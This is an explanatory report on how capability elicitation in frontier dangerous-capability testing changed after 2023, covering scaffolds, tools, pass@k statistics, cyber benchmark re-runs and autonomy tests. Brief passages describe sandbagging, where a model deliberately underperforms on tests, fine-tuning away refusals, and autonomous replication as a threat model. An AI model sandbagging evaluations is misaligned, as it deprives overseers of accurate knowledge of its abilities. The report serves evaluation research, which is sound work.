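# How capability elicitation in frontier dangerous capability testing changed after 2023

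## What is capability elicitation, and why does a dangerous capability test depend on it?

Capability elicitation means adapting a trained AI model's prompts, tools, surrounding software, weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or computing budget so that a test shows what the model can do. Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of text rather than designing its abilities one by one, so they have to find out by experiment whether it can, for example, break into a poorly defended server. A badly done experiment can miss an ability the model has.

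That is a nuisance in ordinary benchmarking, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it can lead to a wrong decision about safety. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) used the term "dangerous capability evaluation" for a test of how far a model is capable of causing extreme harm, for instance through cyberattacks, help with weapons, or copying itself beyond its developer's control. They left the question of whether the model is inclined to do such things to separate "alignment evaluations". They wanted the results to inform decisions about whether to go ahead with a training run, whether and how to deploy the model, what to report to outsiders, and how tightly to guard the weights.

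Several developers have since written such decisions into safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, the developer adds security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. In the version of OpenAI's framework that the report surveys, a "High" rating calls for safeguards, and a "Critical" rating calls for halting further development until the safeguards meet a stricter standard. If a test underestimates a model's capability and places it below a threshold, the commitment to take these measures is not triggered.

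*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) considers a decision maker who must allow or forbid the deployment of an AI system that might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes four steps that connect a test score to such a decision. The tester picks a measure of harm, builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful one, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates back to the harm. For hacking, the proxy is often a capture-the-flag task (CTF), a security exercise in which the player must find a hidden string. For autonomy, testers often convert results on many tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate such as 50% or 80%. Any error in elicitation carries over into the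 CTF score or the time horizon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists proper elicitation among the requirements for an assessment to produce valid findings.

### The main methods

Prompting takes the least effort. A tester rewords the instructions, adds a few solved examples, or asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. The next step is to give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. Tools are of little use to a model that produces one reply and stops, so testers usually combine them with an agent scaffold, a program around the model that lets it plan, call tools, see the results and continue. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists all of these methods, along with setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. It also lists repeated attempts, where the tester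 generates several answers and keeps the best.

Two other methods tend to take more resources. In elicitation fine-tuning, testers train the model a little further before measuring it, to bring out an ability or remove refusals. Testers can also raise the inference budget, which is the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), turns, or amount of time or money the model may use on one attempt. Post-training enhancement is a broader term for any improvement made after pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, by anyone and for any purpose.

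Under-elicitation is testing a model with a setup that leaves some of its abilities unused, so the score is too low. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and what the same model could score with better elicitation. A tester knows only the measured score and can't tell how large the gap is until someone else gets a higher score from the same model, perhaps a year later.

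### One task, two setups

A simple task shows how wide the gap can be. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) asked language models to answer plain-English questions about a database by writing queries in SQL, a database language. In the bare setup, the model received a short description of the setting and the question, and the researchers scored its first query. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 9.1% of 1,034 questions right.

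In the second setup, the researchers ran each query and returned the output to GPT-4, for up to ten turns. The same model now got 73.7% right.

The logs make the reason fairly plain. The standard instructions left out the layout of the tables, so a single query was largely a guess. With feedback, a model could spend early turns looking up tables and columns, try a query, correct it after an error message, and assemble the final query from smaller ones that had worked. The missing layout is only part of the explanation, though, since models still gained a good deal from extra turns when the researchers supplied it. The team ran the same comparison on a second set of tasks, commands for a Linux shell:

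| Model | Database, one turn | Database, up to ten turns | Shell, one turn | Shell, up to ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 73.7% | 34.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.5% | 47.3% | 34.5% | 46.5% |
| text-bison (Google) | 11.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 22.5% |

On the database questions, text-bison scored slightly higher than GPT-4 with one turn but about sixty points lower with ten. A tester who allowed only one turn would have underestimated GPT-4 and ranked the two models in the wrong order. Text-bison's score barely changed with more turns, which suggests that feedback does not give a model a skill it lacks.

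The ten-turn figures may be too high because the loop stopped as soon as the answer was correct. This effectively told the model when it had finished, a signal that a real user doesn't get. But the researchers also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning and action, and let the model decide when to submit. It solved 58.7% of the database questions, so most of the improvement cannot come from the stopping rule. On the shell tasks, ReAct reached only 20.5%, well below the 34.5% of a plain single try. Scaffolds can therefore lower a model's score, and a tester who tries only one may have picked a bad one.

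The same kind of loop works well for CTFs. Yang and colleagues recorded GPT-4 solving one with Bash and Python, adjusting each step based on the previous output until it could submit the flag.

### What a failure leaves open

GPT-4's 9.1% correctly measured GPT-4 with one turn and no feedback. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim made without the elicitation setup is really a claim about a testing configuration. Readers often cannot tell what the configuration was. In the paper's audit of academic papers, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models (models that can work through a problem at length before answering) disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

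*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can put a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. If it fails, it may lack the ability or the setup may be poor, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything the model can do.

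Success on a test proves only that a model can do the task in that test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can reach correct answers on multiple-choice tests by shortcuts, which inflates their scores. Failure does not prove that a model lacks an ability, and this is a problem for safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe. Many safety cases rest on incapability. They infer that a model probably cannot cause harm with a dangerous ability because it did not show that ability in testing, and this inference is only as reliable as the elicitation used in the tests.

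Barnett and Thiergart think this limit is fundamental as long as testers judge capability from observed behaviour. Redwood Research is more hopeful about assessing misuse, because a tester only needs to get more out of the model than an attacker would, not reach its true ceiling. A red team (testers who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, so if it fails, that is decent evidence that they would too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they doubt that current evaluations come near this standard or that testers can match a determined state. Comparing testers' skills with attackers' is also little help in assessing a misaligned model acting autonomously, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

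### Why testers enhance the model first

Testing a model as ordinary customers use it is the wrong way to estimate what an attacker could do with it, partly because the attacker may have the weights. Anyone who has them, through theft or because the developer released them, can train away the model's refusals and keep adding new scaffolds as researchers publish them. Redwood Research observes that no red team can substitute for the entire research community over time. A developer that keeps a model on its own secure servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond to what it finds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives fine-tuning as an example of how testing should change if the company will release the weights. The framework treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

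Users can find new abilities in a model even without access to its weights. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step, called chain-of-thought prompting, could significantly improve its performance. Shevlane and colleagues call such unnoticed abilities a capability overhang. *The Elicitation Game* also refers to numerous cases in which people drew latent abilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

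Models can also score badly because of how their developers trained them. The mild form is refusal. A model that declines to write an exploit scores zero even if it could have written one, so some testers use "helpful-only" versions without refusal training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists helpful-only versions, tool access and minor changes to the weights as ways to reduce the tendency of most risk evaluations to underestimate the worst case.

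Sandbagging, a more serious form of underperformance, occurs when a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, either by its own choice or because its developer designed it to. Shevlane and colleagues compare a developer training a model to pass outside audits to Volkswagen in its emissions scandal. Researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, and they study countermeasures using password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

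### Counting repeated attempts

Attackers can also simply try again, so the number of attempts is part of the setup. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the standard estimate. Run the model n times, where n is at least k, count the c successes, and compute

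pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one. For a whole benchmark, testers average the result over the tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 12 runs. Then pass@1 is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. There are C(12, 4) = 495 possible groups of four runs, of which C(9, 4) = 126 consist entirely of failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. A report could therefore give either 25% or 75% for the same runs. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 68%, but Chen and colleagues show that this kind of estimate is biased and too low on average.

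*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula assumes the runs are independent and n is reasonably large relative to k. Twelve runs is a small sample; Chen and colleagues used 200, for values of k up to 100. The problem is worst when the model never succeeds. Zero successes in 12 runs makes the estimated pass@k zero for every k up to 12, yet at the 95% confidence level the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 22% per attempt. At that rate, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. So even a tester with a perfect setup can miss an ability by stopping too early.

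Extra attempts help most when the user can recognise a successful one. Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100, but the second figure assumes that the user can pick out a sample that passes the problem's tests. A further-trained version, Codex-S, solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to choose the sample, and 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability. An intruder often learns at once whether an exploit worked, but a person following a flawed laboratory protocol may not find out for weeks, so a high pass@100 probably overstates how much the model helps that person.

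### How large the gains looked in late 2023

By the end of 2023, there were many separate results on prompts, tools and scaffolds, but they used benchmarks that were hard to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted these results into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They started with the score of a model trained with an amount of computation C and given an enhancement. They then estimated C′, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the benchmark score as much as five times the training compute would have.

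For example, Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on benchmarks of mathematics and factual knowledge. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain from the tools was more than 20. Toolformer also had a translation tool, but it did not significantly improve translation, so the gain there was about 1.

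Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning they required typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. The compute needed to run the model varied much more, from no increase to a roughly hundredfold increase. The AI Security Institute later cited the research as putting the improvement at between five and twenty times, although some enhancements in the survey exceeded twenty.

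These historical estimates were rough even when they were made. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and relied on papers whose authors had an interest in choosing flattering benchmarks. Some of the models compared were also trained inefficiently for the compute they used, which inflates the ratio. Chain-of-thought prompting looked about as good as a ninefold increase in training compute on several tasks with Google's PaLM, but the gains were smaller when they checked newer models. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step, so a prompt that asks for it should add less today.

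Compute-equivalent gain is also meaningless for many agents. A bare language model cannot run code or browse the web, so on tasks that require either, no amount of extra training would let it match an agent. Davidson and colleagues recommended that testers use the best available enhancements, treat the result as a lower bound, and leave a safety buffer by acting at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy included such a buffer by counting a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time. The right size for the buffer depends on how much capability later enhancements will add, which the survey's own measure could not estimate for these agents.

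## How much did better scaffolds and tools raise earlier cyber scores?

In 2024, two teams took published hacking tests on which language models had done badly, kept most of the tasks, and rebuilt the setup. Both scored 95% or more, up from 5% and 40%. Both also re-ran the old setup with the same models, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the rise came from the agent and its tools, and how much from extra attempts, newer models or changes to the tasks.

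### Meta's exploitation tests and Project Naptime

*CyberSecEval 2*, which Meta released in April 2024, is a suite of security tests for language models. One part measures whether a model can exploit flaws in small programs. A generator writes most of the programs at random, so a model can't have memorised the answers. It also produces an input that triggers the flaw, so the testers know that a solution exists. In the buffer overflow tasks, a program copies its input into a space that may be too small, and any excess spills into a neighbouring variable. A model scores 0.5 for changing that variable at all and 1.0 for changing it to a value within a required range.

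GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on these tasks, and most models scored zero. Meta's researchers found that models with better general coding ability did better, but none did very well. They concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought Meta's setup made the tasks unrealistically difficult. The model received the source code and had to reply with a single JSON data field containing its proposed input. It had to work out the exact length and content of a string without writing out any reasoning, running the program, or finding out whether its answer had worked.

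Their alternative, Project Naptime, was an agent scaffold they had been developing since mid-2023. It gave the model four tools:

- a code browser, for looking up functions and the places that use them
- a Python interpreter, for calculations and for building exact inputs
- a debugger, for pausing the program and inspecting its state
- a reporter, for declaring success or giving up

When the model reported success, a separate controller ran the proposed input and checked the result. Each run could last up to 16 steps, and the researchers allowed up to 20 independent runs per task. They had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses within one run, but this was very inefficient, so they used separate runs to explore different hypotheses.

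GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on the buffer overflow tasks with Naptime, which is the source of the "20x" improvement that Glazunov and Brand reported in June 2024.

### What produced the gain

Twenty runs are also twenty chances to be lucky. To check this, Glazunov and Brand gave each model Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per task and counted the best result. On the buffer overflow tasks, they got these scores:

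| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Resampling alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.20. Every success with Meta's prompt earned only half credit, so a score of 0.20 means that the model overwrote the variable on about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none. The agent clearly accounted for most of the improvement, since a single Naptime run scored 0.71, while Glazunov and Brand expected further resampling to level off around 0.50.

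GPT-3.5 Turbo's score barely rose, from 0.19 to 0.21. One likely reason is that a model needs a certain level of ability to use Naptime at all. It has to request the source code, write valid Python, run the program and report the outcome, all in the right order, and smaller models seldom manage every step in one run. Another is that Glazunov and Brand, like Meta, did not tell the model that it needed to exploit a vulnerability. When they added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 runs rose from 0.26 to 0.72, which means their study had under-elicited at least one model even though it was designed to fix under-elicitation. They expected a similar gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo but gave no result for it.

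The second set of tasks, "advanced memory corruption", requires an input that crashes a program containing a memory bug. The headline result was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76. GPT-4 Turbo's score in Meta's paper was 0.16, not 0.24, so its apparent gain was even larger. But two changes unrelated to the agent account for a good part of that gain.

Glazunov and Brand first added AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it detects an illegal memory access. Without it, an input can corrupt a program's memory without crashing it, so a correct answer may look like a failure. GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, although the tool did not help the model itself.

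They then noticed that many of the generated programs had an unintended easy solution. A helper function aborted the program when it met an unexpected character, and since this function often handled the model's input directly, a stray character could be enough to count as a crash. They removed the fault and ran everything again:

| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Original tasks | Easy solution removed |
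|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Crash detector added, 1 attempt | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Crash detector added, 20 attempts | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The 20-attempt score without the agent fell only from 0.42 to 0.32, so the agent had probably been finding the shortcut more often.

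The corrected column is the one to use. With the crash detector in place, GPT-4 Turbo starts at 0.26. Twenty attempts without the Naptime agent raise its score to 0.32, as does one attempt with the agent, but combining the two raises it to 0.55. Crediting either with the last 0.23 would be arbitrary. Two of the four models scored lower on a single run with Naptime than on a single guess with the crash detector. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 0.27 to 0.22 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.22 to 0.19. A tester who ran each task only once could have concluded that Naptime didn't help these two models.

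There was room to improve on the score of 0.55. The researchers did not tune Naptime extensively for this benchmark, and doubling the maximum number of steps to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the original tasks from 0.60 to 0.76.

Meta's conclusion may well have been right for the models of early 2024. Naptime covered only the memory tasks in C and C++ and did not revisit the poor results on database attacks and other puzzles. Glazunov and Brand also agreed that models were some way from being useful hackers. They thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect a security researcher's daily work, because a benchmark program always contains a bug, while much of real research is finding the right place to look. But Meta's test gave nearly the same score to models that differed greatly in ability, and Glazunov and Brand worried that a test like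 this could miss a breakthrough.

### InterCode-CTF: from 40 tasks to 81

One set of CTFs has a longer series of results. In 2023, *Language Agents as Hackers* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues) introduced InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them when given a plain description, a command line and ten turns for each task.

GPT-4 did best on general skills, solving 20 of 33 tasks, but it solved only 4 of 19 in cryptography and none of the four that required exploiting a compiled program. It solved no tasks after the fourth turn and tended to repeat failed commands with small adjustments. Yang and colleagues concluded that language agents had rudimentary security knowledge but could not perform multi-step cyber tasks out of the box.

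In March 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks. In September, Abramovich and colleagues reached 72 of 100 with EnIGMA, a scaffold whose main novelty was a set of interactive tools, programs that stay open while the model sends them further commands. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported solving 81 of 85 without interactive tools. The work was done at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems.

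Turtayev and colleagues started from the original InterCode agent design, which showed the model only its last five commands and cut each output to 500 characters. They showed it the full history and raised the cap to 3,500 characters. They moved the agent to Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security work, and installed the programs they had seen the model try to use. They also turned on a GPT-4o feature that forces replies into a fixed format, so that commands and flags arrived in a usable form.

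The rest was prompting. GPT-4o alternated between thoughts and commands, as in ReAct. o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, wrote a plan before the twelfth of 30 turns. The agent had up to five attempts at each task and began each attempt from scratch. A more elaborate design that explored several branches at once and kept the most promising did no better.

To find out which parts mattered, the team changed one at a time:

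| Change to the full agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o plans instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No additional software packages | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds, not 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original command parsing, no fixed reply format | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 |

Changing the code that turns a reply into a command lost eight tasks, the most of any change to the scaffold. No other change lost more than four. These figures probably understate what the parts contribute jointly, since an agent that loses one aid can often get by with another. Turtayev and colleagues called ReAct their most significant improvement, but they never removed it from the full agent, so the table doesn't show the effect of doing so.

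### How much of the rise belongs to the setup

The 40% and 95% results differ in the models, the number of attempts and the tasks as well as the setup, so the 55-point gap between them does not measure the effect of the setup alone.

The change in tasks is the easiest to adjust for. Turtayev and colleagues left out fifteen tasks: twelve that depended on unavailable internet resources, two that required vision, and one whose flag was out of date. Counting all fifteen as failures would give a score of 81 out of 100. Other testers have used different selections, and a public version of Yang and colleagues' benchmark keeps 78 tasks and allows three wrong submissions by default. Percentages from different papers on "InterCode-CTF" are therefore only roughly comparable.

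The Palisade team tested GPT-4o with two agents to separate the effect of the setup from that of the model and the number of attempts. With an agent modelled on the original, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten. With the new agent, and GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 in five attempts. Extra attempts therefore explain about 17 of the 53-task rise, and the new setup explains at least 36, since it had half as many attempts as the ten-attempt run.

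Better models can't explain much of the headline gain, either. In the old setup, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4, which solved 40 of 85 tasks in one attempt and 53 in ten, so putting the newer model into the 2023 test would have suggested a decline in hacking ability. The old command parser may have suited GPT-4o badly, which would fit the loss of eight tasks when the team restored it. Even o1-preview solved only 49 tasks in one attempt with the old agent. The smaller, cheaper GPT-4o-mini solved 71 with the new agent, though it had o1-preview's plans and five attempts.

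Contamination is harder to rule out. The flags come from a public competition, and an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags belonging to other tasks. Turtayev and colleagues therefore asked an agent to submit flags without doing any work, and it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Another agent used a web address that appeared only in a different task. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark. But GPT-4o had the same training data in both setups, so memory alone can't explain why it did much better in one of them. Removing all nine tasks from the new agent's 79 and none from the old agent's 43 still leaves a difference of 27.

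Even in the same-model comparison, some of the improvement may be specific to these 85 tasks. The team improved its agent over several weeks by reading logs from the same tasks on which it reported results, and it had no separate set of unseen tasks.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-4o seem to contradict Palisade's. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model solved 19% of high-school-level CTFs, none at college level and 1% at professional level, with ten attempts at each task. The model had Kali Linux and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. Turtayev and colleagues argue that their result contradicts such findings, but OpenAI used a different set of 172 tasks, and nobody has published a run of Palisade's agent on them. It is therefore unknown how much of the gap between 19% and 92% comes from elicitation and how much from task difficulty. OpenAI's testers did note that the model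 sometimes printed large files that filled its context window (the text it can take in at once), which suggests that the setup contributed to the gap, because Palisade's cap on output length prevents this problem.

### Open competitions and elicitation bounties

If a team of four could nearly double a score in a few weeks, other teams might find further gains. Petrov and Volkov (2025) tested this in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* by letting anyone enter an agent in two CTF competitions run with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises.

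The first competition took place over 48 hours in March 2025, with 20 tasks in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and a prize pool of $7,500. The organisers had set the difficulty using their own Palisade agent, expecting AI to solve about half the tasks. That agent solved 14, and four of the other six agents solved 19. The best of those four placed in the top 5% of roughly 400 registered teams.

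These results took very different amounts of work. The developers of CAI, the top agent, spent about 500 hours on a custom scaffold. One individual solved the same 19 tasks after 17 hours of adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Palisade's second entry, which also solved 19, was Claude Code with a prompt for CTFs. The competition was too easy to show whether the extra 483 hours made CAI more capable, since only one task was left unsolved.

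The following week, the agents competed in Cyber Apocalypse, a harder event with 62 tasks and more than 8,000 human teams. CAI solved 20 tasks and finished in about the top 10%. Palisade's Claude Code entry, which had matched CAI a few days earlier, solved 5, and Palisade's other two agents solved 3 and 2. Petrov and Volkov explain in a footnote that about two thirds of the tasks required the agent to interact with an external machine, which they had not designed their harness to do.

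Palisade's zeros on those 40 or so tasks don't measure what the models could do. The missing connection explains only part of the result, because the best Palisade agent solved just a quarter of the roughly 20 tasks it could still reach. Palisade had previously exposed under-elicitation in other people's tests, and this was a clear case in its own work that became obvious only because there was a competitor.

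Petrov and Volkov propose making this kind of competition routine through elicitation bounties, which are prizes for whoever gets the best performance from a model on a given task. Hundreds of CTFs take place every year, and adding a track for AI agents would be cheap. The results would also depend less on one team's assumptions. But skilled entrants are hard to attract. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI, and none accepted, although CAI's developers came forward on their own. Only two AI teams entered the second event. Entrants picked their own models, so a better score does not by itself show better elicitation. Bounties would also be hard to use for the most sensitive tests, because a developer is unlikely to give the public a version of its model without refusal training.

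Anthropic also entered Claude in the first of these events, one of seven competitions it entered in 2025, and Claude solved 19 of the 20 tasks. In that year's picoCTF, progress was slowest while a researcher pasted tasks into the ordinary chat window and discussed them with Claude, and far quicker once Claude could use Kali Linux directly. In a network defence contest, the researchers accidentally gave Claude an outdated version of its command-line tool, and its performance suffered. Even with tools, Claude solved nothing in PlaidCTF or in the qualifying round for DEF CON, two of the hardest competitions. The one task it missed in the easier, 20-task event was also the one that the fewest human teams solved.

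### When the tool does part of the hacking

Kali Linux contains programs that any attacker can download. Testers can also write tools for the model, but then it is less clear whether they are measuring the model's ability or their own.

Anthropic described tests on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Models using a custom toolkit called Incalmo fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others, but failed almost completely without the toolkit. That improvement is as large as Naptime's, but the developers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and the toolkit would need additions before it could threaten real networks.

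In a later comparison by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.5, working with a command line and Kali Linux, gave up while still surveying a network. It got further with Incalmo because the toolkit supplied the information about the weakness and carried out that step of the attack automatically. The newer Sonnet 4.5 recognised the weakness itself using only the standard tools. The older model's score with Incalmo therefore reflects the model and toolkit together. That score is still relevant to misuse, since a capable attacker could write a similar toolkit, but it would be a poor guide to what a novice could do with the model alone.

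### Do prompts and tools still matter in 2026?

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic test of how the setup affects cyber scores. In this project by national AI institutes and government offices, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two unnamed open-weight models on 79 tasks from InterCode-CTF and the 40 professional-level CTFs of *Cybench* (2024), with ten attempts per task. They then varied one part of the setup at a time. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a tool had a statistically significant effect on the success rate. The choice of benchmark affected it far more than any other factor.

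Extra prompting, if anything, lowered scores slightly. On InterCode-CTF, the stronger model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts with the basic prompt, about 62% when the testers told it to reason for longer, and about 63% when they added a worked example. For the weaker model, the figures were 56.5%, 55.6% and 50.8%.

The tool result is less striking on inspection, because the testers removed either the Python tool or the command-line tool from the scaffold but left both programs installed on the machine. The models soon began running Python from the command line, or shell commands from within Python. Working around the missing Python tool raised token use on InterCode-CTF thirteenfold for one model and 120-fold for the other. Seah and colleagues suggest removing the programs themselves in future, which would test whether an agent needs them.

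Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores by more than any planned change raised them. A search for error messages such as timeouts and missing files turned up possible faults in 40% of the weaker model's failed attempts and 13% of the stronger model's. One task description named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that the virtual machine could not make, and both models failed it every time. A more capable model might have found a way around some of these faults, but these two models' scores are probably too low.

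In the same exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million brought almost no additional successes. The stronger model often ran out of tokens, but this was because it tended to repeat itself. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may behave differently. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the score of one of the two models. It is unclear which one, because the detailed analysis and the summary of findings name different models. The recommended practice is to try a few settings on a handful of tasks before the full test, choose a token limit past the point where more tokens stop helping, and check that the agent has what it needs to complete every task.

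These findings don't contradict the 2024 results. Naptime and the Palisade agent replaced setups in which a model could not see what its commands did, or could not reliably issue them, while the joint exercise made small changes to an agent that already worked. Similarly, in the Palisade ablations, most single changes to the finished agent reduced the number of tasks solved by only two to four out of 85. The joint exercise also had limited power to detect modest effects because it used only two models and two alternative prompts. In addition, a change that helps one model may hurt another. *Cybench* found that a fuller terminal and web search improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results but made GPT-4o's worse.

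Scaffolds may be losing some of their value as developers train models to use tools. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compares the best available scaffolds with a minimal one on software engineering tasks. The advantage peaked in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and the gap has since shown signs of narrowing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark was running out of hard tasks. However, AISI states in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its own simple scaffold and token limit understate what models can do in cyber tests, and that it keeps them so that results remain comparable over time.

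### From chatbots to coding agents

The difference between talking to a model and letting it act was still very large in 2026, at least for people without hacking skills. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 participants a series of hacking challenges and let half of the participants use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The benefit was mostly too small to be statistically significant. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals.

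In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. Participants in the trial had been allowed eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and supervisors did little more than deal with hung processes.

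RAND changed several things at once, so this result can't be attributed to the agent scaffold alone. The models were newer, the agent could execute its own commands, and a person no longer had to understand the advice and carry it out. Separating these effects would take at least two more tests, one with the 2025 models inside Claude Code and one with the 2026 models as chatbots. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target. This saved time and money, so the reported figures may somewhat overstate speed and understate cost.

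How much a person's skill matters once agents do the work is also unclear. Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a later competition. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), elite teams with agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. This seems to conflict with RAND's finding. Task difficulty could explain the discrepancy, since RAND's targets were passive systems that Claude Code could handle almost alone, and an expert has more to add where the agent gets stuck. Differences between the teams that chose to use agents and those that didn't could also explain it.

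## Did autonomy scores rise in the same way?

Autonomy tests measure whether a model can carry out long, open-ended tasks without human help. From the start, their designers gave models a command line and showed them its output. This is much of what Project Naptime had to add to Meta's hacking tests, so autonomy tests had less room for improvement from a better setup. On autonomy and general agent tasks, the gains from new scaffolds since 2023 range from zero to about 36 percentage points.

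### Four simple agents in 2023

The baseline comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested GPT-4 before its release. The team later became a separate organisation, METR. They were concerned about "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means that an AI system could earn money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a strategy failed. They wrote 12 tasks that they considered easier than this and tried four agents once on each:

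| Agent | Model | Tools | Tasks completed (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-simple | GPT-4, release version | Command line | 2 |
| GPT-4-early-delegate | GPT-4, pre-release version | Command line, browser, subagents | 1 |
| GPT-4-delegate | GPT-4, release version | Command line, browser, subagents | 4 |
| Claude-assistant | Claude 1.3 | Command line, browser, subagents | 2 |

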